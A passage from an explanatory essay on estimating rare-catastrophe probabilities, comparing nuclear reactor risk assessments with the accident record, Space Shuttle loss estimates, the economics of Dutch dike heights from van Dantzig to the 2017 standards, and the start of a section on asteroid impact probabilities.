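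This test works even if the reactors differ because, as Rose and Sweeting explain, the expected number of accidents in a fleet is the sum of the expected numbers for its reactors. If half the reactors had a rate of 1 in a million and the other half a rate of 19 in a million, the average would be 1 in 100,000, and the test would give the same result as if every reactor had that rate. The test therefore refutes only a claim about the average of all reactors over all years. Some plants may still have had a rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower, but the test cannot identify them.

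The test does not show that 1 in 10,000 is right either. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. Rose and Sweeting's four accidents give a similarly wide interval, from 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400.

The American record is weaker evidence because it contains only one meltdown, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 4 per cent. At WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 it is 17 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 32 per cent. This record alone therefore casts doubt on the lowest rate but does not contradict the other two.

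### Raju's test of the manufacturers' estimates

Manufacturers have published much lower figures for their newer designs. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at 7.1 × 10^−7 per reactor-year, or 1 in 1.4 million. Westinghouse gave 5.1 × 10^−7 for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 10^−7 for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission called the chance of an accident in the country "1-in-infinity".

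Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, asked how likely such figures were to be right, given eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. He began by treating all rates as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If λ is a very low rate, T the number of reactor-years and n the number of accidents, the probability that the true rate is λ or lower is approximately

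(λT)^(n+1)/(n+1)!.

For the AP1000, λT is 0.0078 and n is 8, so the probability is about 3 × 10^−25. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 3 × 10^−19. These numbers are far too small to take literally, as Raju acknowledges, but the average reactor was clearly not this safe.

This result is harder to apply to the AP1000, since none of the eight accidents happened at one. Two were at French gas-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. Raju tried to allow for progress by letting the accident rate fall as the industry gained experience, and the probability for the AP1000 was still only about 10^−17. But he assumed that the rate had fallen by at most a factor of 50. Westinghouse's figure is about 1,000 times lower than the observed average, so his assumption largely ruled out the necessary improvement before he looked at the data.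 The accident record leaves Westinghouse's claim unproven, which is a weaker conclusion than Raju's.

He also argued that reactor suppliers' resistance to accident liability shows that the industry doubts its own numbers. Areva estimates the frequency of large releases at 7.7 × 10^−8 per reactor-year. At that rate, a $100 billion accident would cost less than $8,000 per reactor-year on average, which a supplier could easily afford. But a company that believed the estimate might still refuse liability, since one such accident would bankrupt it.

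Raju's treatment of India's clean record is more convincing. In 2011 the prime minister called the country's safety record impeccable after 335 reactor-years without a major accident. The total had reached 394 by the time of Raju's analysis, but even at a rate of one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, there would be a 67 per cent chance of having none in 394.

### The NRC's reply

After Fukushima, critics complained that PRAs predicted far lower accident rates than the record showed. In 2013 George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner who had served on the 1997 seismic hazard committee, started the project that led Siu and colleagues to reply. They collected published estimates of core damage frequency, which ranged from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. They objected that such calculations treat all reactors as interchangeable.

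Plants differ in their cooling systems, backup generators and exposure to floods and earthquakes, and they change over time, partly in response to earlier accidents. Siu and colleagues found recent PRA estimates of the chance of core damage at 61 American reactors, including damage from fires, floods and other hazards. The estimates ranged from 4 × 10^−6 to 1 × 10^−4 per reactor per year and averaged about 5 × 10^−5, or 1 in 20,000. At that average, roughly 100 reactors would together have about a 1 in 200 chance of a core damage accident each year. WASH-1400 had also estimated 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but Siu and colleagues considered the match largely a coincidence because the WASH-1400 total did not include earthquakes or fires.

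They also estimated a rate of 3 × 10^−4 from the American record alone, with a 90 per cent range of 1 × 10^−5 to 8 × 10^−4. The PRA average lies well inside this range, so it is consistent with the record.

This is a good reason not to apply a worldwide rate of 1 in 3,700 to a particular plant. It is a weaker objection to adding up the predictions for all plants and comparing the total with the number of accidents, since that comparison allows for differences between plants. The NRC staff conceded that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. They also noted that the published ranges for PRA results usually leave out model uncertainty.

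Whether reactors have become safer since the accidents is harder to test. At Rose and Sweeting's rate of one meltdown per 3,700 reactor-years, the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since the end of 2011 would have had about a one in five chance of passing without a meltdown. The lack of meltdowns in that period is therefore only slight evidence of improvement. The fairest test of a PRA would compare an accident with the estimate the plant's owner had made beforehand.

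### TEPCO's estimate for Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in a million per reactor-year at full power, and about ten times lower for most phases of a shutdown, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its study of the accident. For six reactors running for 40 years, a rate of 1 in a million implies about a 1 in 4,000 chance of any core damage accident. In the accident, three of the plant's six reactors melted down within days of each other.

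TEPCO's analysts had considered only faults that began inside the plant, such as broken pipes and failed pumps. Japan had no guidelines for tsunami PRAs, and in 2003 its regulator had let plant owners decide whether to carry out PRAs at all. The accident therefore shows that the risk from internal faults was a poor guide to the total risk, though TEPCO may have calculated the risk from internal faults correctly.

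The analysts had considered a loss of all power, but they assessed each reactor separately and assumed that it could draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing each year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

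*PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) reports that trouble at one reactor also hindered recovery at others. Vehicles carrying emergency power supplies began to arrive about six hours after the blackout, but workers did not complete the first connection to Unit 2 until the following afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the connection. Before the accident, analysts had generally discounted external floods, although floods had already affected nuclear plants at Blayais in France in 1999 and Madras in India in 2004.

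Since December 2013 Japan's regulator has required a probabilistic risk assessment every five years, and the assessments for restarted plants now include earthquakes and tsunamis. But the estimates for internal faults are still very low. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 Japanese pressurised-water reactors with 26 American ones of the same generation. The Japanese estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^−7 to 4.3 × 10^−6 per reactor-year. Narukawa and colleagues wrote that these were on average about ten times lower than the American estimates, though the plant figures they list imply a factor of about seven.

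The researchers doubted that the Japanese reactors were really that much safer. New emergency facilities built after Fukushima reduced the calculated risk by only about half. Some Japanese plants switch their emergency cooling to a new water source automatically, but so do some American ones. Japanese analysts also use failure rates that are up to ten times lower for some important equipment, such as certain pumps and generators. The researchers did not rerun the Japanese models with American data, so they could not say how much of the gap these lower rates explain. The accident record will not soon show whether the reactors are that safe, because 11 reactors with an average rate of 2.5 × 10^−6 a year would have one such accident in about 36,000 years.

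### Smaller accidents and their costs

Meltdowns are so rare that some researchers have turned to lesser accidents for evidence. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) collected 216 events from 1952 to 2014, including some at fuel factories and waste stores, and ranked them by cost. It found that the rate of events costing at least $20 million had fallen substantially since the 1960s, to about 0.003 per reactor per year, but that Chernobyl and Fukushima accounted for 84 per cent of all losses.

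With 388 reactors in operation, they estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is between 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 84,000 per reactor-year, lower than the observed rate of one such accident in about 15,000 reactor-years. The estimate assumes that the changes made after Fukushima brought no benefit. It also extends a curve into a range with only two observed accidents, so the upper end of the loss distribution is very uncertain.

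Rose and Sweeting looked for signs of learning in two lists of lesser accidents and got different answers. In Benjamin Sovacool's list of 99 accidents, the accident rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A list of 16 from the newspaper *The Guardian* showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Reporting may also vary between countries. Sovacool's list has 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in the rest of the world. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or just more publicity.

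### Evidence from near misses

A precursor is an incident in which some but not all of the steps to a severe accident occur. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Operators at Three Mile Island responded similarly 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in time to prevent a severe accident.

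To estimate a rate from such incidents, analysts take what went wrong as given and use a PRA model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They add these conditional probabilities for all the precursors and divide by the reactor-years in which they occurred. Suppose a fleet has 22 precursors in 500 reactor-years. If 20 of them each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage and the other two each had a 1 in 20 chance, the total is 0.12, with five-sixths of it coming from those two. Dividing by 500 gives 2.4 × 10^−4 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 4,200.

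The first large American study of this kind appeared in 1982 and covered the years 1969 to 1979. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives the NRC's estimate for that period as 2.3 × 10^−3 per reactor-year, or about 1 in 430. That was nearly 50 times WASH-1400's estimate. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, replied that the 1982 study had greatly overstated the risk.

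The treatment of Three Mile Island is one reason to suspect an overestimate. The NRC gave it a conditional probability of 1 because the core did melt. Wheatley and colleagues object that the same incident need not always end in a meltdown, since the relief valve could have closed. American commercial reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so counting this one accident as a certainty would by itself produce a rate of about one per 400 reactor-years. Leaving it out would also be hard to justify, because it was the most informative event in the record.

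For the United States after 1980, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a rate of about 6 × 10^−5, close to the average in recent PRAs. They took this as support for current PRA estimates below 1 in 10,000. But their estimate is only partly independent of PRAs, since analysts use PRA models to calculate how close each precursor came to core damage. A model that leaves out a route to a meltdown may also understate the danger of incidents that went partway along that route. The NRC's models had not included 30 per cent of the significant precursors between 2000 and 2010.

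The method's strength is that it makes analysts study events they had not imagined. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles from Daiichi, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami left only one of four outside power lines working, and the operators used it to save the reactors. Analysts who study precursors treat that day at Daini as a serious warning, even though it is a success in a count of meltdowns.

### The Space Shuttle

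NASA's Space Shuttle flew often enough for its record to test the predictions. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

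Experience with other rockets had already made the managers' figure hard to believe. A range safety officer, who protected the public from stray rockets, had found 121 failures in almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might achieve 1 in 50, and careful selection and inspection of parts might improve this to slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials had argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply because a vehicle that carried people had to be far more reliable, but needing a more reliable vehicle was not evidence that they had one.

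The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent. The engineers who spoke to Feynman made their estimate knowing that Challenger had been lost, but it also fits the 110 flights that followed, in which NASA lost one more shuttle.

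Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The risk also changed as NASA modified the shuttle. NASA's analysts later calculated that it had been about 1 in 10 on the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones.

Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger accident, and insulating foam had struck shuttles many times before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing. NASA's managers took the safe return of those earlier flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Feynman, writing about Challenger, compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

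## How the Dutch set the height of their dikes

For centuries, Dutch engineers built each dike to hold back the highest flood recorded there. At Hook of Holland, where Rotterdam's shipping channel meets the sea, the record was 3.28 metres above mean sea level, set in 1894. A government committee appointed in 1939 abandoned this method and calculated that dikes should allow for a level of about 4 metres there by 2000. On 1 February 1953, a storm raised the sea to 3.85 metres, and many dikes in the south-west were still too low.

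The flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, broke dikes in 67 places, and caused between 1.5 and 2 billion guilders in damage. A skipper steered his ship into a dike and kept the water out of the lowest and most crowded part of the country, where about 3 million people were in danger (Bos and Zwaneveld, *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, 2017).

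On 18 February the minister responsible for waterways set up a commission of engineers, the Delta Committee. He saw two choices, either raising more than 1,000 kilometres of dikes by a metre or more, or shortening the coast by damming the sea inlets (Delta Committee, 1962). The committee recommended closing most of the inlets, but the routes to Rotterdam and Antwerp had to stay open, so the dikes along them had to be higher. The committee asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam and its head of statistics, David van Dantzig, how much higher. His main case was Central Holland, which includes much of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

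### Fifty years of tides

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. With frequency on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Each equal rise in water level therefore reduces the annual probability of exceeding it by the same factor. This gives the formula p(h) = c e^(−ah), where p(h) is the annual probability that the water exceeds level h, c is a constant, and a determines how steeply the probability falls.

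Extending the line gives probabilities for levels that nobody has seen. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) used the line h = 2.03 − 0.75 log p, where h is the level in metres, p is the probability that the level is exceeded in a given year, and the logarithm is to base 10. On this line, the 1 in 50 level, about the rarest that 50 years of records can show, is 3.3 metres. The 1 in 10,000 level is 5.0 metres, and the 1 in 100,000 level is 5.8 metres.

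No one could tell from the records whether the line stayed straight that far. Friction might make extremely high levels rarer than the line implied, but the highest floods on record tended to lie above it, which suggested that they came from a different kind of storm. Van Dantzig's colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only storms that had followed similar tracks. In a draft of *Economic decision problems for flood prevention*, van Dantzig (1954) reported that this increased the height needed to halve the exceedance probability from 18 to 24 centimetres. Reducing the probability from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000 takes 7.6 halvings, which add up to 1.4 metres at 18 centimetres each or 1.8 metres at 24.

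He tried two other curves, but one fitted badly and the other used only the highest tide of each year, which left much less data. He admitted that nothing guaranteed the line would hold in the long run, but defended it as the best use of the only reliable records. The 1953 flood hardly tested the line, because on the committee's final figures the sea had a 1 in 220 chance of passing 3.85 metres in any year, and so about a one in four chance of doing so at least once between 1888 and 1953.

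### The cheapest height

Van Dantzig treated choosing a dike's height as a cost-minimisation problem. In his simplest model, the water does no damage until it passes a critical level, and then it destroys everything the dike protects, which is worth V. The present chance of such a flood is p0 a year. Raising the dike by X metres reduces that chance to p0 e^(−aX), so the expected loss is p0 V e^(−aX) a year.

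To compare future losses with building costs today, he discounted them at a yearly rate d. An endless series of equal yearly losses is then worth one year's loss divided by d. If the work costs a fixed sum I plus k for each metre, the total cost is

I + kX + p0 V e^(−aX)/d.

Every extra metre costs the same but prevents less damage than the one before. The total is lowest when the cost of the next small step equals the loss it prevents, which means k = a p0 V e^(−aX)/d. Solving for X gives

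X = (1/a) ln(a p0 V/(d k)),

and the remaining flood probability is

p0 e^(−aX) = d k/(a V).

The present flood probability, p0, affects how much the dike must rise but not the best final height. A country with poor dikes has more building to do than one with good dikes, but both should build to the same height if the other values are the same.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a university teaching text, lists the committee's values for this calculation. The protected property was worth 24.2 billion guilders, each metre of dike cost 40.1 million, and the discount rate was 1.5 per cent. The steepness a was 1/0.33 per metre. The best flood probability is therefore

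(0.015 × 40.1 million × 0.33)/24.2 billion = 8.2 × 10^−6 a year.

If the existing dikes could withstand 3.25 metres of water, their flood probability was about 1 in 50. The best increase in height is then 0.33 × ln(0.020/0.0000082), or about 2.6 metres, which gives a final height of 5.83 metres. If they could already withstand 3.85 metres, the increase is only 2.0 metres and the final height is the same. The English summary of van Dantzig's contribution to Mathematisch Centrum's *Rapport Delta Commissie 3* (1960) rounds the resulting flood probability to 8 × 10^−6, or 1 in 125,000, and the height to about 6 metres.

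An error in one of the inputs changes the best flood probability much more than the best dike height. If the protected property is worth twice as much, the best probability is half as large, but the dike needs to be only 23 centimetres higher. It is also safer to build too high than too low. According to the 1960 summary, building 46 centimetres too high wastes the cost of 21 centimetres of dike, while building 46 centimetres too low wastes the cost of 53 centimetres.

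### Doubtful constants

Van Dantzig knew few of these inputs well. For each one he had a range that specialists were confident contained the true value, though it was not a statistical confidence interval. In his 1956 paper he took the end of every range that called for a higher dike, assuming high flood probabilities, valuable property, fast-sinking land, cheap construction and a low discount rate. This gave 6.73 metres, but he thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst for every input, and reasonable combinations gave about 6 metres.

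Policy makers would have received nearly the same advice in 1956 and 1960 on how high to build, but different estimates of how safe the dike would be. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) uses the 1956 inputs to calculate a flood probability of about 1 in 25,000 for a 6-metre dike, five times the figure in the 1960 report. The two calculations used different tide curves and starting levels.

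The discount rate was especially awkward. Van Dantzig expected interest of about 4 per cent a year and assumed the value of the protected property would grow by about 2 per cent, so he discounted future losses at the difference, about 2 per cent. Halving this rate halves the best flood probability. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

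He also questioned the use of expected losses, because an average can be a poor guide when a society faces few comparable risks, and it ignores how widely the losses might vary. He thought the damage would rise sharply once a flood covered more land than the country had the means to reclaim, and that the nation might then not survive. He could not estimate the probability or cost of such a flood, so he left it out of the formula.

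### The value of lives

The model so far included only property. Van Dantzig first looked at what the state already spent to save lives, for example by removing unguarded railway crossings. The amounts varied enormously, because the state spent freely on dangers that drew public attention and refused small sums for others.

For the 1960 report, Van Dantzig and his colleague J. Kriens considered other measures of the value of a life. One was the income a person would have earned minus what they would have consumed, but this was negative for old people and nearly all women. Another was the insurance on senior civil servants who travelled by air, about 45,000 euros each in Bos and Zwaneveld's conversion. At that value, the 1,800 deaths of 1953 would have justified making the dikes only about 3 centimetres higher. Van Dantzig and Kriens thought this was clearly too little.

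They settled on doubling the material damage to cover lives, cultural treasures and the shock of losing control of events. For the 1953 flood, the doubling works out at about 450,000 euros per death. Van Dantzig did not claim a scientific basis for the factor of two and said that the responsible authorities should choose it. He added that part of the political decision "already hides itself" even in the choice of the other constants.

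Because the height depends on the logarithm of the damage, doubling the damage adds only about 23 centimetres to the dike, and multiplying it by ten would add about 76. This was a great advantage for a mathematician trying to advise a government quickly, because people who disagreed widely about the value of a life could still agree roughly on a height.

### Why the law said 1 in 10,000

The legal standard for Central Holland was much weaker than van Dantzig's optimum. According to Eijgenraam, a 1958 law set it at an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, with a design level of 5 metres at Hook of Holland. Van Dantzig wrote in 1960 that he was greatly disappointed.

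One reason for the gap was the Delta Committee's guess that a dike would usually survive water somewhat above its design level. The committee supposed that this made the chance of a flood 12.5 times lower than the chance of water exceeding that level. A standard of 1 in 10,000 would then give a flood probability of 1 in 125,000, which was the optimum. The exact match suggests that the committee may have chosen the factor to reconcile the two numbers. TU Delft instead attributes the weaker standard to later political discussions, though it agrees that people expected dikes to be safer than the standard implied.

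The country lost nothing by building lower if the guess was right. But if the guess was wrong and dikes failed as soon as the water passed the design level, the committee's own inputs imply that stopping at 1 in 10,000 saved about 33 million guilders in construction and added about 148 million to the discounted expected losses.

Other areas got their standards with less analysis. Kind explains in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that the committee set the coastal standards by comparing each area's potential damage with Central Holland's, and ignored the cost of the dikes, which Van Dantzig's formula also requires. For the Rhine and Meuse, a separate commission chose 1 in 1,250 in 1993. It considered nothing stricter because earlier dike works had damaged the river landscape. All these standards became law in 1996.

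### Eijgenraam's correction

Dikes sink and the sea rises, so dikes need raising again over time. Van Dantzig assumed that each later raising would only make up for the lost height and return the flood probability to the same value, so the first raising had to allow for all future growth in wealth. Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, pointed out that this was inconsistent, because applying the formula again at the second raising, with more property behind the dike, would give a lower target for the flood probability than before.

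He showed that a country should instead control the expected yearly loss, which is the flood probability multiplied by the damage. In his basic model, the authorities let this loss grow to a fixed upper limit, then raise the dike enough to bring it down to a fixed lower limit. They raise the dike when doing so would cut the expected yearly loss by an amount equal to one year's interest on the cost of the works.

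Eijgenraam tested the method with van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs of 1956. The damage from a flood was 20 billion guilders and grew by 2 per cent a year, while the water rose by 1 centimetre a year relative to the dike. Raising a dike by the optimal 129 centimetres cost about 116 million guilders, and a year's interest on that sum at 4 per cent was 4.6 million guilders. These inputs give the following limits.

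| Moment | Flood probability per year | Damage from a flood | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk in 1953 | 1 in 4,150 | 20 billion guilders | 4.8 million guilders |
| Just after raising the dike in 1953 | 1 in 120,000 | 20 billion guilders | 0.17 million guilders |
| Just before the next raising, in 2026 | 1 in 18,000 | 86 billion guilders | 4.8 million guilders |

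By 2026 the dike is due to be raised another 129 centimetres, although its flood probability is less than a quarter of what was tolerable in 1953. Of this increase, 73 centimetres make up for the rise in the water and 56 for the growth in wealth. Van Dantzig's method would have added only 75 centimetres every 75 years.

The correction hardly changes how much the dikes should first be raised. Eijgenraam's formula gives 236 centimetres in 1953, compared with 244 when he recalculated van Dantzig's result. The correction matters more for the law, because a legal standard set as a fixed probability becomes too weak as the country grows richer.

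Two of van Dantzig's forecasts were wrong, but their errors nearly cancelled out. Over the next 50 years the Dutch economy grew by about 3.8 per cent a year, nearly twice as fast as he had assumed. The sea at Hook of Holland rose at a rate of only about 22 centimetres a century, not the metre in his pessimistic case. Together, these rates made the expected loss grow by 4.4 per cent a year, close to the 4.6 per cent he had feared. His formula would have worked badly with the true figures, because the recommended height rises sharply when the growth rate, here 3.8 per cent, is almost as high as the interest rate of 4 per cent.

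### Dikes that fail from below

Van Dantzig's model assumed that a dike fails only when the water reaches the critical level. A dike can also collapse at a lower level, for example through piping, in which water seeps underneath and washes out the sand. In the 2000s a national project known by its Dutch initials, VNK, began to calculate the chance of flooding from all the main causes.

Kind reports that flood probabilities turned out to be, on average, two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested, partly because engineers had underestimated piping. The Delta Committee had guessed they would be 12.5 times lower, so if these averages apply to Central Holland, it was wrong by a factor of 25 to 60. TU Delft reports a larger gap on the rivers, where dikes designed for a water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of occurring often had about a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

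These figures are also calculations, and they depend on how well engineers know the soil under a dike. Eijgenraam noted that the flood defences of New Orleans had recently collapsed under the pressure of the water well before it reached the top. Leaving out such collapses resembles the treatment of fire in WASH-1400, where analysts carefully calculated one set of failures and judged that the rest hardly mattered. A higher dike on the same weak soil may also be little safer.

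### Damage and cost, area by area

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, partly because wealth and population had grown since the 1960s. The committee did not compare costs with benefits. Kind's analysis, which the government had commissioned to prepare new standards, made that comparison for the country's 53 large protected areas.

The analysis used a version of Eijgenraam's model and more than 600 flood simulations. The simulations replaced the assumption that a flood destroys everything. Water from a broken river dike could stand 4 or 5 metres deep, while most coastal floods would be shallower and cover less land. A survey of households put the value of preventing one death at about 7 million euros. Deaths, injuries and other harm without a market price made up about 30 per cent of total damage.

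Three areas show how the best standard depends on both damage and cost.

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Damage divided by cost | Best flood probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the great rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
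| Zutphen, on the IJssel | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

Zutphen has less than a tenth of the Betuwe's potential damage but should have a much stricter standard, because its dikes are short and cheap to improve. Across all the areas, Kind found that the best standard was 1 in N, where N is about 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. Van Dantzig's simple formula gives nearly the same rule, with ln(10)/0.055, or about 42, in place of 38 at the government's discount rate of 5.5 per cent.

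The formula also explains most of the difference between the 1960 figure of 1 in 125,000 and Kind's 1 in 13,700 near Rotterdam, through two changes unrelated to the behaviour of the sea. Kind's discount rate is 3.7 times the 1.5 per cent used in the earlier calculation. The ratio of damage to cost was about 790 with the 1960 inputs, which is 3.7 times the later value.

Kind concluded that standards along the Rhine and Meuse were too weak, while many on the coast were relatively strict. The calculations did not support raising every standard tenfold. For a best estimate of 1 in 2,000, the 80 per cent range typically ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, mostly because of uncertainty about flood damage in 2050. The ranking of the areas was more robust than the exact values, as rankings had been in the American seismic studies.

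Some of the remaining uncertainty was political. Kind assumed that the government would repay three-quarters of households' losses, and added 8 per cent to the material damage because households dislike the risk of ruin. If the government repaid only half, the addition would be 41 per cent. It had no legal duty to pay either share.

### The standards of 2017

In 2014 the government accepted the cost-benefit results as a basis for policy. Bos and Zwaneveld, who worked at the same policy bureau as Eijgenraam, estimated the saving in investment at 7.8 billion euros. New standards that took effect in 2017 limit the probability of flooding itself, so engineers must now account for piping and other failures as well as high water.

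Cost-benefit analysis alone could leave a few people in great danger if their area held little property or was expensive to protect. The 2017 standards therefore also limit the chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year for anyone living behind one of the main dikes. This is 20 times the American safety goal for prompt death near a reactor. If a flood would kill 1 per cent of the people in an area, after allowing for evacuation, its probability must be no higher than 1 in 1,000 a year, even if a weaker dike would be cheaper overall. For much of the northern coast, Kind's economic optimum was about 1 in 500 a year. The individual limit would be stricter than that wherever a flood would kill more than 0.5 per cent of residents.

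The authorities have until 2050 to bring the dikes up to these standards. Kind had proposed that they start planning work on a dike when its risk passes the standard, because large dike works take about 20 years and, on the optimal schedule, the risk takes about as long to rise from the standard to its upper limit.

How much work this will take depends on how fast the water rises. At Hook of Holland, a rise of 78 centimetres makes the water about ten times more likely to exceed any given high-water level. A dike that now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too low would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance. At the late twentieth-century rate of about 22 centimetres a century, a rise of that size would take some 350 years. For some dikes along the lower rivers, Eijgenraam derived a rise of up to 2.2 centimetres a year from a high climate scenario, which would reach 78 centimetres in about 35 years.

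## How asteroid impact probabilities are calculated and announced

Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid they have already found will be on a given day years ahead, so they can estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth on that day. Dutch engineers could estimate how often the sea would pass a given height, but not in which winter it would do so. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 3.1 per cent. Five days later, it had lowered its estimate to 0.004 per cent.

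Astronomers have not yet found most asteroids of that size. For the undiscovered ones, they can estimate only a background rate, the average number of impacts per year by objects of a given size or energy. A known asteroid's impact probability is based on different evidence and is much easier to check.

### Craters, fireballs and asteroid counts

The Moon has no weather to wear its craters away, and geologists have dated rocks from the Apollo landing sites. They can therefore count the craters on a surface of known age and work out how often craters formed. To get a rate for the Earth, they must convert crater sizes into asteroid sizes and allow for the Earth's larger area and stronger gravity. The result is an average over billions of years.

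Small objects hit Earth often enough for researchers to count the impacts directly. Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux*, which draws partly on satellite records of fireballs, reports that a car-sized rock enters the atmosphere about once a year and a house-sized one every few decades. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia with the energy of about half a megaton of TNT. The explosion damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review written for NASA.

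For larger asteroids, astronomers estimate how many cross the Earth's path and multiply that number by the average chance that a given one hits. The European Space Agency (ESA) estimates that there are half a million objects about the size of 2024 YR4, which is roughly 60 metres across. If each had a 2-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year, one would hit about every 1,000 years.

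Astronomers estimate how many asteroids are still undiscovered by checking how often a survey picks up objects already in the catalogue. If 95 of 100 large asteroids in a new survey are already known, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete. This estimate will be too high if the missing asteroids follow orbits that make them hard to see, so analysts also simulate which orbits a telescope would miss. For asteroids of 2024 YR4's size, ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) reports fewer than 20,000 known objects, under 4 per cent of the estimated total.

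### Spaceguard and the remaining risk

In 1992 a NASA workshop led by the planetary scientist David Morrison proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would spend about 25 years looking for asteroids wider than a kilometre. If an asteroid somewhat larger than that hit Earth, it could fill the atmosphere with dust and ruin harvests around the world.

Morrison and Clark Chapman estimated in 1994 that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that an object about 2 kilometres wide would hit the Earth in the next century and kill a large fraction of humanity. If it killed a quarter of the 5.6 billion people then alive, the risk would average 1,400 deaths a year. That is surprisingly high for a danger that WASH-1400 had used in 1975 as a yardstick for very small risks. They put an American's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying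 in an air crash.

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids. In 2011 it reported that surveys had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93 per cent.

Finding an asteroid can lower the probability of impact that people should assign to it, even though its path stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids, and one of them hits every 500,000 years on average. If astronomers show that 950 will miss for the next century, the subjective probability of an impact during that time falls from 1 in 500,000 a year to about 1 in 10 million, with the remaining risk coming from the other 50. If they had instead found one on course to hit, the probability would have risen, but governments would have had time to deflect it. Searching reduces the risk of comets from the outer solar system much less, because astronomers may discover them only months or a few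 years before they arrive.

Once surveys had found most of the largest asteroids, more of the remaining risk came from smaller ones. In 2003 a NASA team led by Grant Stokes recommended a search that would remove 90 per cent of the risk from asteroids below a kilometre, which meant finding most of those wider than 140 metres. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of them by 2020. A second NASA team kept the 140-metre target in 2017 and favoured an infrared telescope in space. By 2025 surveys had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres. The infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, is due to launch no earlier than September 2027.

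### From points of light to a probability

Astronomers measure an asteroid's positions against the stars and find the orbit that fits them best. Because the measurements contain small errors, many slightly different orbits fit almost as well. A computer can calculate how a large sample of these orbits would develop under the gravity of the Sun, the planets and the Moon. If 300 out of 10,000 equally likely orbits hit the Earth, the impact probability is 3 per cent.

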